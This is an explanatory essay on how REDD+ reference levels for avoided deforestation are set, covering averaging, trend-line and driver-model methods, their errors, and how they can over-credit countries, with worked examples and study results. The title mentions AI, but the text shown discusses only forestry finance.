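# Reference levels for avoided deforestation: how they are set, how they are inflated, and what they imply for paying for restraint in AI

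## What a reference level is and how it determines a payment

REDD+ is the framework under the United Nations climate convention (the UNFCCC) through which developing countries can receive money for cutting greenhouse gas emissions from their forests. REDD stands for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and the plus sign adds conserving forest carbon, managing forests sustainably and increasing the carbon they store. Governments built the framework through a series of annual decisions, collected in the UNFCCC's *Decision booklet REDD+* (2016). Under these decisions, a country starts with a national strategy and capacity building, moves on to policies, and ends with actions whose results it measures, reports and submits to verification.

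Money paid for verified results is called results-based payment, which Angelsen, Hermansen and colleagues (2018) define in *Results-based payment* as "a transfer of money conditional upon achieving a predetermined performance target". In REDD+ the result is normally a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that did not enter the atmosphere. (The unit converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.) Before the Copenhagen climate conference of 2009, many people expected a global carbon market to buy these tonnes. It did not come about, and most of the money up to 2018 came from public budgets, with Norway and Germany as prominent donors. In 2017 the Green Climate Fund, a funding arm of the convention, offered $500 million for REDD+ results at a fixed price of $5 a tonne. Donors liked the arrangement because it looked safe, since they would not have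 to pay a country that achieved nothing.

Satellites can measure how much forest a country cleared last year, but nothing can measure how much it would have cleared without the prospect of payment. In Brazil, for example, deforestation fell sharply after 2004. *A stepwise framework for developing REDD+ reference levels* (Herold, Angelsen and colleagues, 2012) describes a continuing debate over whether the cause was good policy, or falling commodity prices and the global economic crisis. A payer has to take a position on such questions before it can calculate how many tonnes of avoided emissions it is buying. The reference level is that position expressed as a number, the emissions assumed to occur without the payment.

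### The formula

A reference level is a quantity of emissions per year, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, against which a country's actual forest emissions are set. (UN documents distinguish a "forest reference emission level", which usually covers emissions only, from a "forest reference level", which also covers carbon that growing forests remove from the air. The logic of payment is the same for both.) The country builds the number from data on a run of past years, the reference period. The comparison takes place in later years, the crediting period. For each year of the crediting period:

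payment = price × (reference level − actual emissions)

The formula applies when the country's emissions are below the reference level. In the simplest arrangement, a country whose emissions exceed the level receives nothing and owes nothing.

Both emission figures are themselves estimates. Angelsen, Boucher and colleagues (2011), in *Guidelines for REDD+ Reference Levels*, set out the standard method, which multiplies two inputs. "Activity data" give the area that changed, in hectares a year, mostly from satellite images. "Emission factors" give the tonnes that each hectare releases, which field teams estimate by measuring trees in sample plots. So for deforestation:

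emissions = area cleared × emissions per hectare

Both inputs depend on judgment as well as measurement. Somebody has to decide how much tree cover makes a piece of land a forest and which stores of carbon to include: trunks and branches, roots, dead wood, soil.

Brazil's Amazon Fund, to which Norway committed up to $1 billion, illustrates the calculation. Brazil's space research institute measured the area cleared each year, and the fund compared it with a reference level, which was initially the average for 1996 to 2005. The fund assumed that every hectare held 100 tonnes of carbon, equivalent to 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and priced each tonne of carbon dioxide at $5. Each 1,000 square kilometres by which a year's clearing fell short of the average therefore represented 36.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, or $183.5 million.

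The assumption about carbon per hectare was deliberately cautious. Brazil's national climate policy of the same period used 485 tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare, and at that figure the same trees would have been worth about $243 million. Since the factor multiplies both the reference level and the later emissions, an error in it changes the payment by the same proportion. An error in the reference level alone can change the payment by a much larger proportion, because the payment depends on the difference between two large numbers. If a country's true reduction is 10 million tonnes and its reference level is 10 million tonnes too high, the payment doubles, even if the error is only a tenth of total emissions.

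The formula also sets only a maximum payment, which donors are not obliged to pay. By the Amazon Fund's own method, Brazil's results from 2006 to 2016 were worth $21.5 billion, but it had received less than 6% of that when Angelsen and colleagues wrote in 2018. They trace part of the gap to a disagreement over whether the money was a reward for what Brazil had already done, as Brazil believed, or an incentive for what it would do next, as the donors believed. The UN convention publishes each country's results on an information hub, but the governing decision states that a listing there creates no rights or obligations for anyone.

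### Business as usual, additionality and over-crediting

The emissions that would have occurred without the payment scheme are the country's business-as-usual emissions. A reduction is additional if it would not have happened without the payment. With these two ideas the payment splits into two parts, assuming that actual emissions lie below both the reference level and business as usual:

payment = price × (business as usual − actual emissions) + price × (reference level − business as usual)

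The first part pays for real reductions. If the reference level is above business as usual, the second part is positive and pays for no reductions. The scheme then over-credits the country, meaning that it pays for more tonnes than the country avoided. Such a reference level is inflated, whether through intent, error or an unforeseen change in conditions. If the level is below business as usual, the second part is negative and the country is not paid for some of its reductions. Only the sum of the two parts can be observed, because the split depends on business-as-usual emissions, which nobody can observe even after the event.

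Angelsen (2008), in *How do we set the reference levels for REDD payments?*, uses the phrase "tropical hot air" for credits with no extra effort behind them. Hot air arises only when the level from which credits are counted is above business as usual. Angelsen distinguishes it from cheap reductions, which critics of forest credits sometimes fail to do. A country that stops clearing at a cost of $0.50 a tonne and sells credits at $5 a tonne makes a large profit, but the reductions are real.

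How much the error matters depends on what the buyer does with the tonnes. A donor that pays for reductions that never happened has wasted money. If a company or government uses the same tonnes to offset its own emissions, it keeps emitting because of them, and the atmosphere ends up with more carbon than if the trade had not taken place. Standards for individual forest projects therefore tend to require each project to show that its activities go beyond what would have happened anyway. Chagas, Costenbader and colleagues (2013) point out in *Reference Levels* that this test is hard to apply to a whole country or province. Schemes at that scale often rely on a cautious reference level instead, so whether they pay only for additional reductions depends heavily on one number.

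### What the UN decisions require

The rules for setting a reference level are short. At Bali in 2007, governments said that trial projects should measure reductions against historical emissions, "taking into account national circumstances". Decision 4/CP.15, from 2009, extended this approach to national reference levels, which countries should set "transparently taking into account historic data, and adjust for national circumstances". It did not specify which years the data should cover or which circumstances count.

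Decision 12/CP.17, from 2011, contains most of the limited guidance on reference levels. It makes them, in tonnes a year, the benchmarks for assessing each country's performance, and requires them to be consistent with the country's national greenhouse gas inventory. It endorses a stepwise approach, in which a country can start with the data it has and add better data, better methods and more carbon stores as its capacity grows. A country can use a subnational level until it has a national one. Countries should update their levels "periodically as appropriate" to reflect new knowledge and trends.

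Submitting a reference level is voluntary. But under a later decision, from the 2013 Warsaw conference, a country seeking results-based payments should have a reference level in place, along with a national strategy, a forest monitoring system and a system for reporting on social and environmental safeguards. A country that wants the payments is therefore mostly choosing when to submit a reference level and what method to use.

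Under an annex to the 2011 decision, the submission should contain enough information for an outsider to reconstruct the level. A country should not leave out significant carbon stores or activities, and should explain why it leaves out any others. UN-appointed experts then examine the submission in a technical assessment.

These rules are mainly about openness. They let a country average five years or fifteen, project a trend or ignore it, and count almost anything it can document as a national circumstance. Two competent teams could follow the guidance, use the same satellite record and arrive at quite different levels. The negotiators knew of the danger, since they called in the preamble of the 2011 decision for rules flexible enough to fit national circumstances while "avoiding perverse incentives". Angelsen and colleagues suggest in their 2018 chapter that this flexibility may have been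 necessary to get many countries to take part.

The payer has less incentive than an ordinary buyer to push back against a high reference level. Herold and colleagues observe that donors, governments and the organisations that run forest projects may all prefer a high estimate of business as usual, because it makes any policy or project appear more effective. Norwegian politicians, for example, have repeatedly said that the fall in Brazilian deforestation equals 70 years of Norway's own emissions, although nobody had rigorously shown how much of the fall Norway's money caused.

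### Three jobs for one number

Much of the argument over reference levels arises because people use a single figure to predict business-as-usual emissions, mark the point at which payment begins, and share money fairly between countries. Ambiguous vocabulary adds to the confusion. Angelsen noted in 2008 that people used "baseline" for at least three different quantities: past emissions, projected business-as-usual emissions, and the level from which credits count. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Points of Reference* was still distinguishing the same three meanings in 2013.

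Prediction is a question of fact, even though nobody can check the answer, so it should use whatever data and methods forecast best. Herold and colleagues propose including a national circumstance in the forecast only if it makes the prediction less biased or more precise. A road that the government has financed and begun to build may qualify, while a country's poverty qualifies only if it helps to predict clearing.

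The point at which payment begins is a policy choice, and the literature calls it the "crediting level" or "financial incentive benchmark", among other names. It can equal the forecast, and most discussion assumes that it does. A scheme may also set it lower, so that the country contributes some reductions unpaid, or higher, to persuade reluctant countries to join. Setting it higher can make sense because a heavily forested country that has cleared little gains almost nothing from a level equal to its past emissions, and might stay out and clear more later. Angelsen accepts that generous levels may be necessary for wide participation, but warns that they raise the risk of hot air.

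Reference levels can also be adjusted for fairness, which has nothing to do with forecasting. The climate convention holds that countries have "common but differentiated responsibilities", and one reading of this principle would give the poorest countries higher levels and middle-income countries lower ones. The reference level would then be a way to distribute aid, counted in tonnes.

A proposal from the early negotiations shows how easily a forecast of emissions can be confused with a decision about who should get more money. It would have used a "development adjustment factor" to raise the reference levels of countries with low income per head. Angelsen lists four arguments for it. One is that deforestation in the poorest countries is likely to accelerate, because they are presumably at an early stage of clearing. The others are that poor countries have less capacity to act and so need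 larger transfers, that they bear less responsibility for climate change, and that REDD+ should move resources to the very poor. These last three are reasons to give a poor country more money, but not reasons to believe that its emissions would otherwise have risen. The adjustment raises the reference level whichever argument is used to justify it, so the extra payment appears in the accounts as avoided emissions.

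The 2011 guidelines by Angelsen and colleagues separate forecasting from equity. They propose adjusting the reference level only where evidence shows that the change makes it a more reliable forecast, and dealing with equity afterwards, when a scheme decides how to link payments to the level. This seems sounder, because a donor that wants to give a poor country more can pay a higher price per tonne or make a grant without altering the estimate of what happened to the forest. Negotiators have not adopted this approach. Herold and colleagues report that no UN decision distinguishes the forecast from the payment benchmark. Doing so would mean admitting that the benchmark could be lower than the forecast, which would reopen the dispute over which countries should bear the cost of climate policy.

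### An example country

A hypothetical country has the following forest emissions over a ten-year reference period, in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Mt):

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions (Mt) | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 95 | 85 | 70 | 60 |

At the end of year ten, the country signs an agreement with a donor at $5 a tonne. Its emissions average 60 Mt a year over the five-year crediting period that follows. If they stay below the reference level throughout, the payment averages $5 × (reference level − 60) million a year. Each 1 Mt added to the reference level therefore earns the country another $5 million a year, or $25 million over the five years, with no change in what happens to the forest.

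The emissions record is not enough to determine what the level should be, or therefore how much the donor should pay. Emissions rose for three years, peaked at 130 Mt and then fell by more than half. During the crediting period they averaged 60 Mt, the same as in the last year before the agreement. Clearing might have kept falling without the agreement, in which case the donor's money achieved nothing. Or the earlier fall might have come from a slump in crop prices that has since ended, and holding emissions at 60 Mt took expensive enforcement. The government may also argue that it paid to bring emissions down from their peak before any donor offered money, and that a level close to 60 Mt would penalise it for acting early.

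## Reference levels set by averaging past emissions

The most common way to set a reference level from such a record is to average it, without accounting for what caused the emissions. The country divides its total forest emissions over the reference period by the number of years. It uses the result as the reference level for every year of the crediting period, assuming that emissions would have stayed at their past average without the payment.

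The example country emitted 1,000 Mt over its ten recorded years, an average of 100 Mt. The last five of those years add up to 420 Mt, an average of 84 Mt. Its emissions in the crediting period average 60 Mt in either case, and the donor pays $5 a tonne:

| Years averaged | Reference level (Mt) | Credited reduction (Mt a year) | Payment a year | Payment over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 10 | 100 | 40 | $200 million | $1 billion |
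| Last 5 | 84 | 24 | $120 million | $600 million |
| Last 3 | 71.7 | 11.7 | $58 million | $292 million |
| Last 1 | 60 | 0 | nothing | nothing |

The choice between a ten-year and a five-year average is worth $400 million to the country over the crediting period. Every row uses the same accurate data, so the difference comes entirely from the length of the averaging period.

*Optimal durations of reference and crediting periods for estimating emission reductions* (Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff, 2026) cites a 2022 count by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) in which more than 80% of countries used historical averages. An earlier count, by Sandker, Neeff and colleagues, covered submissions instead of countries. By September 2020, 50 countries, which accounted for about three quarters of global deforestation, had submitted 60 reference levels to the UN climate convention, and 80% of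 those levels were historical averages. Brazil was an early case, with what FAO (2014) describes as a "10-year rolling average". FAO has also been involved in the practice, and reports that it gave technical support to 70% of submissions.

### How many years each scheme requires

Where the UN decisions leave the length of the reference period open, the main schemes that pay for forest results or issue credits for them fix it, and they disagree by a factor of two:

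| Scheme | Reference period | Crediting period | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank carbon fund | 10 years, unless the country justifies another length | Flexible, often 5 years | Methodological Framework 3.0 (2020) |
| ART-TREES | 5 years | 5 years | Version 2.0 (2021) and the 2025 draft of version 3.0 |
| Verra's jurisdictional standard | 4–6 years | 4–6 years | Version 4.1 (2024) |
| Reporting to the UN | Flexible, often 10 years | Flexible, often 5 years | No fixed length in the UN decisions |

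The World Bank's Carbon Fund, part of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, has asked for past emissions to be averaged over ten years since it first released its rules in 2013. The Facility's *Glossary of Terms* (2025) still lists those rules among the fund's working documents.

ART, the Architecture for REDD+ Transactions, issues credits to countries and provinces under a standard called TREES. Its programmes cover about a quarter of the world's tropical forests. In a May 2026 decision, the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which decides which kinds of carbon credit deserve a quality label, described the TREES 2.0 reference period as the five years before the crediting period (ICVCM 2026). ART released version 3.0 the following month, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *TREES 3.0*. The 2025 consultation draft of version 3.0 kept the five-year average.

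Verra, another body that sets standards for carbon credits, used to require a longer period. Verra's *JNR Version 4 Public Consultation Summary of Comments* records its proposal to cut the reference period from 8–12 years to 4–6. (JNR stands for Jurisdictional and Nested REDD+, the part of Verra's rules that covers whole countries and provinces.)

So far these rules have applied to only a small share of the tonnes that countries claim. In its 2022 update on REDD+ reporting, FAO counted 11.5 billion tonnes of emission reductions reported to the UN, where countries choose their own period. It counted 146 million tonnes reported to the Carbon Fund and ART together, a little over 1% of the UN figure.

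### Why both short and long periods go wrong

Forest clearing varies a lot from year to year because the El Niño weather pattern brings dry years in which fires spread, and because local policies and crop prices change. An unusual year may distort a reference level based on only one or two years. Averaging over more years reduces its effect.

Suppose that a country's emissions vary at random around a constant level, with each year independent of the last and a standard deviation of σ. The gap between the average of n reference years and the average of m crediting years then has a standard deviation of

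σ × √(1/n + 1/m)

With a five-year crediting period, doubling the reference period from five years to ten reduces this only from 0.63σ to 0.55σ. Even an infinitely long reference period would leave 0.45σ, because emissions also vary from year to year during the crediting period.

A trend has the opposite effect. If emissions change by a steady amount each year, their average equals the level at the middle of the reference period, which is (n + m)/2 years before the middle of the crediting period. The reference level is therefore off by (n + m)/2 times the annual change. The average is five years out of date when both periods last five years, and seven and a half years out of date if the reference period is extended to ten.

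If a country's emissions are falling by 4 Mt a year for reasons unrelated to any payment, a five-year average puts its reference level 20 Mt above business as usual, and a ten-year average puts it 30 Mt above. At $5 a tonne, the donor pays $100 million or $150 million a year for reductions that would have happened anyway. If emissions are instead rising by 4 Mt a year, a ten-year average puts the reference level 30 Mt below business as usual. A government that cuts emissions 20 Mt below business as usual is then still 10 Mt above its reference level and receives nothing.

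The best length thus depends on how large the random swings are compared with the trend, and that is a question about real forests.

### A test on 71 tropical countries

Gamarra and colleagues tried to answer this question with satellite data. They used annual maps of tropical moist forest from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to measure the area cleared each year from 1990 to 2025 in 71 countries and territories. They used area as a stand-in for emissions because most accounts hold carbon per hectare constant for each forest type. They left out forest degradation.

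For each country they then imagined that a scheme had started in every possible year. With a ten-year reference period and a five-year crediting period, the earliest window compares 1990–1999 with 2000–2004. The next compares 1991–2000 with 2001–2005, and so on to the end of the data, which gives 22 windows. They repeated this for every combination of lengths that fits into 36 years. For each combination they calculated what they call the Reference-Crediting Period Discrepancy:

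discrepancy = Σ |crediting average − reference average| ÷ Σ reference average

Both sums run over all of that country's windows. The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. In the example country, which has only one window, the discrepancy is 40% with a ten-year reference period (a gap of 40 Mt on a level of 100 Mt) and 29% with a five-year one (24 Mt on 84 Mt).

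Averaged across the 71 countries, the main results were:

| Reference period | Crediting period | Average discrepancy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 7 years | 51% | 45–56% |
| 10 years | 5 years | 56% | 51–61% |
| 5 years | 5 years | 69% | 64–75% |

A reference period of twelve years with a crediting period of seven gave the lowest figure, but ten and five years were statistically hard to tell apart from it. Five and five, the lengths used in TREES 2.0 and within the range Verra allows, were clearly worse. Gamarra and colleagues recommend extending the reference period from five years to ten and keeping the crediting period at five. They did the first version of this work to help Verra define its reference periods. Their results support a reference period closer to the range that Verra proposed to abandon.

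Treating countries with a trend differently might give better results. Gamarra and colleagues fitted a standard time-series model to each country's record and classed a country as trending if the model had to use year-to-year changes instead of the levels themselves. Six countries had an upward trend, 21 had a downward trend and 44 had none. Short periods worked best for the trending countries, as the arithmetic above suggests, with three years each for the reference and crediting periods. Countries without a trend did best with 16 reference years and 20 crediting years.

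In practice, setting separate reference periods for the two groups of countries gains almost nothing. Few governments would wait 20 years to be paid, so the useful comparison is with a five-year crediting period. The result is then 48% for the trending countries with three reference years and 52% for the others with fourteen, or 50% overall. Using twelve reference years for every country gives 52%.

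The discrepancy was higher in the countries without a trend, which surprised the researchers. This suggests that random swings cause more error than trends at the reference period lengths schemes actually use. Gamarra, Yanai and Neeff call these swings the "dominant error source" in a slide presentation. Better satellite maps would remove some of the swings, because some are mapping errors. The original version of the maps missed about 9% of forest changes and wrongly reported about 8%. Other swings would remain even with better maps, because clearing itself varies from year to year.

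When the researchers chose the best pair of lengths for each country separately, the average discrepancy fell to 11%. But they picked each pair after seeing the whole record, and some of the periods were so long (up to 34 years) that only a few windows fitted into the data. A government choosing in advance could not rely on getting a discrepancy close to 11%, and one with a free choice could pick the years that would earn it the largest payment.

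### What the discrepancy does and does not measure

Most REDD+ programmes report emissions 10% to 40% below their reference level. Gamarra and colleagues compare this range with their minimum discrepancy of 51% and conclude that the choice of periods alone creates uncertainty of the same order as the reductions countries claim. Carbon standards require detailed uncertainty calculations that cover sources such as map errors, but not year-to-year swings.

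The comparison is a serious reason for caution about any single claimed reduction of, say, 20%. It does not show what fraction of all claimed reductions are false, because the discrepancy is between clearing in two periods, not between actual clearing and business as usual.

The data also reflect real mitigation, because they cover years in which several countries adopted forest policies and REDD+ programmes expanded. Gamarra and colleagues did not try to separate the effects of these efforts from other causes. Suppose the historical average was 100 Mt and emissions would have stayed there under business as usual, but a government's policies cut them to 60 Mt. The average was a perfect reference level, yet the discrepancy is 40%. If emissions would instead have risen to 140 Mt and policy held them at 100 Mt, the average was 40 Mt too low, yet the discrepancy is zero. Mitigation can therefore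 make averages look like worse or better forecasts than they are, and the study's results don't show which effect is larger.

The 51% is an average across countries, so it describes a typical country better than a typical tonne. A small territory with little forest counts as much as Peru, although a scheme would buy far more tonnes from Peru. Small places may also have more erratic records.

The ranking of the period lengths is more reliable than the percentages. Mitigation, map errors and small territories affect every combination of lengths, and it is hard to see why they would make five years look so much worse than ten if it were not actually worse. The researchers' slides call the ten-year and five-year periods of the Carbon Fund and UN reporting "well-calibrated". Although ten years is better than five, that description seems too generous for a method that typically misses by more than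 half the reference level.

### Why the errors do not cancel out

Schneider, Lauer and colleagues (2025), in *Inputs to the draft ART TREES 3.0 standard*, argue that a scheme's overpayments to some countries and underpayments to others would not balance out, even if the discrepancy is the same for rises and falls in emissions. They work at the Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, and submitted their comments when ART consulted on the new version of its standard. Their preliminary look at deforestation records also found that the average of one five-year period is often a poor guide to the next.

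Payments cannot be negative. Suppose two countries each have a reference level of 100 Mt a year. Business-as-usual emissions are 70 Mt in the first, where clearing is falling, and 130 Mt in the second, where it is rising, so the reference levels are right on average. If neither government acts, the scheme still pays the first country for 30 Mt a year, while the second receives nothing and owes nothing. If each government cuts emissions by 20 Mt, the first is paid for 50 Mt, while the second, now at 110 Mt, receives nothing for the same cut.

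The second government will probably expect this. If it needs the money to finance its forest policy, it may drop the policy, or it may never join. The first has a strong incentive to join and can undercut other sellers, because most of its credits cost it nothing to produce. So the overpaid countries supply a larger share of the credits than they would if every country took part on equal terms.

Crediting past years makes this worse. The draft of TREES 3.0 allowed a country to start its first crediting period up to four years before ART accepted its initial proposal. By then, the country knows its emissions for most of those years. Verra allows up to five years. The World Bank's fund does not buy credits for reductions made before the payment agreement.

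Some features of the TREES draft have the opposite effect. A country's reference level could not rise from one crediting period to the next unless the country added new activities or carbon stores to its accounts. A country that cuts its emissions also lowers the average used to set its next reference level, so later levels tend to be stricter. But both effects depend on the country staying in the program. The draft set no general minimum period of participation, though it required 20 years for credits that airlines use under the international aviation scheme. A country not bound by that requirement could leave if its new level looked unprofitable, and keep what it had earned.

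Schneider and colleagues expect significant overestimation on balance, mostly because of short-term swings in emissions and less because of long-term trends. They add that the problem shrinks as the real reduction grows. A country that halves its emissions has probably done something to reduce them, whatever its reference level, but a reported cut of 10% may only reflect an unusually high average.

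Gamarra and colleagues looked for the averaging length with the smallest gap in either direction, but a donor loses money only when the level is too high. In the 21 countries with a downward trend, a longer average includes more of the earlier years of heavy clearing. The example country has such a trend, and averaging over ten years instead of five raises its payment by two thirds. Ten years is probably the better general rule, since most countries in the study had no trend, but it is a poor rule for a country where clearing was already falling steeply before anyone offered to pay.

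### The case for averages all the same

A major practical advantage of a historical average is that outsiders can check it. Angelsen and colleagues recommended in their 2011 guidelines that countries provide enough information with each reference level for reviewers to assess the data and methods. For a historical average, that means the years covered, the area cleared in each year and the emissions per hectare. Outsiders can estimate much of this independently from satellite images. Gamarra and colleagues computed average clearing for 71 countries from a single public dataset, without asking any government for information.

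Averages also leave a country little room to inflate its reference level. A government that forecasts its own deforestation can cite planned roads, population growth or rising demand for palm oil, and a reviewer has to argue with each claim. An average relies on deforestation that has already happened. Once a scheme has also fixed the number of years and how recent they must be, the country has few choices left that could raise the level, mainly how it measures the area and the carbon. This is a good reason to prefer one standard averaging period, even though tailored periods appear to fit the records far better.

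The errors of an average are also easy to understand. Anyone who knows that clearing has been falling for ten years can tell that the average is too high, and roughly by how much. An error in a forecasting model with a dozen inputs is much harder to find. A scheme that recalculates the average every five years will also eventually reflect a change in conditions, if the country is still taking part.

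None of this makes the average a good forecast, but its defenders can reply that the alternatives may be no better. Schneider and colleagues want more research on models that predict clearing from its causes, but even they write that it is uncertain whether such models would be more accurate. When Verra revised its rules, several commenters wanted reference levels to decline over time. Verra deferred the idea to a later update and in the meantime kept a simpler safeguard, under which the average may not exceed the emissions from losing all the threatened forest that remains. Verra also said that it would allow rising trends once there were "methodologically robust and credible options" for estimating them.

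## Reference levels projected from trends and models

A projection forecasts how emissions would have changed, rather than assuming they would have stayed at their past average. The simplest projection is a straight line drawn through past emissions and extended into the crediting period.

### Fitting a trend line

The only input is one emissions figure for each year of the reference period. The modeller fits a line to these figures by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the figures. Extending the line gives a separate reference level for each crediting year. The modeller decides which years to include and whether the line should be straight or curved.

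For the example country, the line through all ten years falls by 5.6 Mt a year and gives these levels:

| Year | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference level (Mt) | 69.0 | 63.4 | 57.7 | 52.1 | 46.5 | 57.7 |

The country's actual emissions average 60 Mt, so it earns nothing, whereas it would earn $200 million a year under the ten-year average. The settlement rules also affect what it earns. If the scheme settles each year separately and emissions are exactly 60 Mt every year, the country earns a total of $62 million for years 11 and 12 and owes nothing for the three years when its emissions exceed the reference level.

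Fitting the line to the last five years instead gives a much steeper fall of 12.5 Mt a year. The average level drops to 21.5 Mt, and the level for year 15 is below zero, which is impossible for clearing. Yet this line accounts for more than 99% of the variation in the years it covers, compared with only 56% for the ten-year line, so a close fit to the past is poor evidence that a trend will continue.

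Trend lines are least accurate when emissions are about to change direction. Suppose the donor had arrived at the end of year 5, after emissions had mostly been rising. A line through years 1 to 5 projects average emissions of 146 Mt a year for the next five years. Emissions in those years averaged 84 Mt without any donor, so the donor would have paid $310 million a year for reductions it didn't cause. If the reference level had been a five-year average instead, the donor would have wasted $160 million a year.

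For year 13, the 90% prediction interval around the ten-year line runs from 18 to 97 Mt. Even that range assumes that emissions scatter at random around a straight line, which they plainly do not in this country.

### Papua New Guinea's rising line

Papua New Guinea submitted a reference level to the UN in 2017 that used a linear regression on emissions from 2001 to 2013 to project emissions for 2014–2018, according to the technical assessment (UNFCCC 2017). In PNG REDD+'s *First Forest Reference Level (FRL1) 2014-2018*, the government argues that emissions had risen steadily, that the trend line accounted for 84% of the variation, and that an average would have underestimated business as usual.

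In the version the country used to report results, the reference level rises by 1.68 Mt a year, from 43.4 Mt in 2014 to 50.1 Mt in 2018. Against this level, UNFCCC (2019) records reductions of 4.0 Mt for 2014 and 5.0 Mt for 2015, and UNFCCC (2022) records 13.8, 24.4 and 23.2 Mt for the next three years. The five-year total is 70.3 Mt.

Over the five years, the line totals 37.6 Mt more than emissions would have at the country's 2009–2013 average. More than half of the claimed reduction therefore depends on the forecast that emissions would keep rising. The reported figures imply that they fell instead, from about 39 Mt in 2014 to 27 Mt in 2018. The regression cannot show whether forest policy was very effective or the rise would have ended anyway.

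To meet the Green Climate Fund's rules, Papua New Guinea recalculated its reference level from the 2009–2013 average, with a limited upward adjustment, which gives a flat 42.2 Mt a year. Its funding proposal (PNG REDD+, 2026) offers the fund its results for 2014 to 2016, measured against the recalculated level. For its second UN reference level, the country replaced the trend line with the average for 2009–2018, to apply from 2019 to 2027.

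When PNG REDD+ defended its first reference level, it remarked that only a few countries had projected a rising trend and none had projected a falling one. Yet Gamarra and colleagues found that clearing was trending downward in far more countries than upward. The periods differ, but we would expect this pattern if governments used a trend line only when it raised their reference level. Another, more innocent explanation is that a government may not want to be penalised for a fall it believes its own policies caused.

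### Modelling the causes of clearing

A driver model tries to forecast clearing from its causes. In its simplest form it is an equation such as:

clearing = a + b₁ × crop price + b₂ × length of roads + b₃ × population + b₄ × remaining forest

The modeller collects past values of all these quantities, usually for many provinces or countries, and estimates the coefficients (a and the b's) that best reproduce past clearing. The modeller then forecasts each driver for the crediting period, puts the forecasts into the equation to predict the area cleared, and multiplies that area by emissions per hectare to get tonnes of emissions. Unlike a straight line, the equation can produce a turning point, for example when a road programme ends or little accessible forest is left.

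It also gives the modeller many more choices, including the drivers, the places and years used to estimate the coefficients, and the forecast for each driver. Suppose that in the example country each 10% rise in crop prices adds 4 Mt to predicted emissions. A forecast that prices will rise by 25% then adds 10 Mt, worth $50 million a year, to the reference level. Reviewers could not show that the forecast was wrong until the years it covered had passed.

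Angelsen, Boucher and colleagues (2011), in *Modalities for REDD+ Reference Levels*, suggest adjusting the reference level for prices at the end of the period, once actual prices are known. If prices stayed flat, the extra 10 Mt would disappear. The country would no longer gain from an exaggerated price forecast, or lose money because a price boom outside its control had made forests harder to protect. But the government would not know its exact target when deciding how much to spend on enforcement.

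This remedy works less well for drivers the government controls. Angelsen and colleagues note that development plans can indicate future clearing, but that many are never carried out and that using them gives governments a reason to inflate their levels. If the model uses the roads a government actually builds, the government can raise its level by building more.

Remaining forest is an easy driver to measure, but it can still mislead projections. Under the widely used forest transition theory, clearing speeds up while forest is plentiful and slows down as it becomes scarce. Griscom, Shoch and colleagues (2009), in *Implications of REDD baseline methods for different country circumstances*, checked this against national data for 56 tropical countries. Clearing had slowed slightly in the group with the most forest and the least clearing, and had increased in the group with the least forest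 left, the opposite of what the theory predicts in both cases. The data were coarse, but a model that assumed the transition would have raised the reference levels of the heavily forested countries without justification.

### Simulating where clearing will occur

Spatial simulations divide a map of a country into small cells. The modeller supplies past forest maps and data on slope, soil, roads and settlements, and the software estimates which features made cells likely to be cleared. It then assigns future clearing to the cells it rates most likely to be cleared. The modeller can convert the resulting map into emissions using a figure for the carbon in each cell.

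*A comparison of baseline methodologies for 'Reducing Emissions from Deforestation and Degradation'* (Huettner, Leemans and colleagues, 2009) discusses two such programs, GEOMOD and CLUE-S. Both need the total area to be cleared as an input, which is an important limitation for setting reference levels. The modeller typically takes this total from an average, a trend or a driver model, so a detailed map can rest on a very simple national forecast.

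The map can still change the emissions total, since a hectare of dense forest holds more carbon than a hectare of thin forest. If clearing is moving into denser forest, emissions can rise even as the cleared area shrinks. But the modeller controls the inputs that determine where the model places future clearing. Huettner and colleagues warn that a country could propose a dense road network or leave out a planned national park, and so overstate its future emissions.

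### How accurately the methods predict

In 2023, researchers reviewed the methods in use for setting baselines and ran the broadest comparison of them so far, covering 2,794 countries, states and provinces. They calculated baselines for roughly four billion combinations of method, dataset and reference period. The forecasting methods were a historical average, a straight line, a curve and four versions of a model that used up to 12 drivers of deforestation. To measure accuracy, they compared predicted clearing with actual clearing in a later period of the same length as the reference period.

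The median jurisdiction had a median error of 78% of actual clearing. For nine in ten jurisdictions, the median error was between 55% and 356%. The researchers discarded forecasts below zero, so any error above 100% must be an overestimate. The error figures therefore also leave out the worst failures of steeply falling trend lines, like the five-year line above.

The driver models had significantly smaller errors than the averages or the fitted lines and curves, and their baselines for a given jurisdiction were closer together. The standard deviation of a jurisdiction's baselines was typically 171% of their mean across all methods, but between 61% and 71% for the driver models alone. The forecasting method affected accuracy more than the choice of forest map, which mattered more than the length of the reference period.

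These results support driver models, but the test had limits. It included places far outside the tropics and treated all satellite-detected loss of tree cover as deforestation. More importantly, researchers with no money at stake chose the drivers and applied them uniformly, whereas a government that stands to earn more from a higher forecast might use such models differently.

The 2026 study by Gamarra and colleagues covered only averages, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the advantage of driver models. But it found random swings in clearing, and these limit how accurate any projection can be, because a model based on roads and population will not predict a drought year.

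### Which countries gain

Older comparisons are more useful for showing who benefits from each rule than for measuring accuracy. Griscom and colleagues imagined that a payment scheme had begun in 2000 and that every country then cut its emissions by 10% from the level it actually reported for 2000–2005. They calculated how many credits each of seven proposed rules, and a simple average for comparison, would have issued for the same reductions. The main results were:

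| How the rule sets credits | Credits compared with real reductions | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Average for 1990–2000 | Somewhat fewer | Countries where clearing had already slowed |
| Past emissions combined with a global rate or a share of stored carbon | Somewhat fewer | Countries with much forest and little clearing |
| Past emissions, with half the global clearing rate as a minimum | Slightly more | Countries with much forest and little clearing |
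| Partial credit within 20% of past emissions | About twice as many | All groups |
| Yearly instalments of the carbon in unprotected forest | About ten times as many | Countries with low clearing rates |

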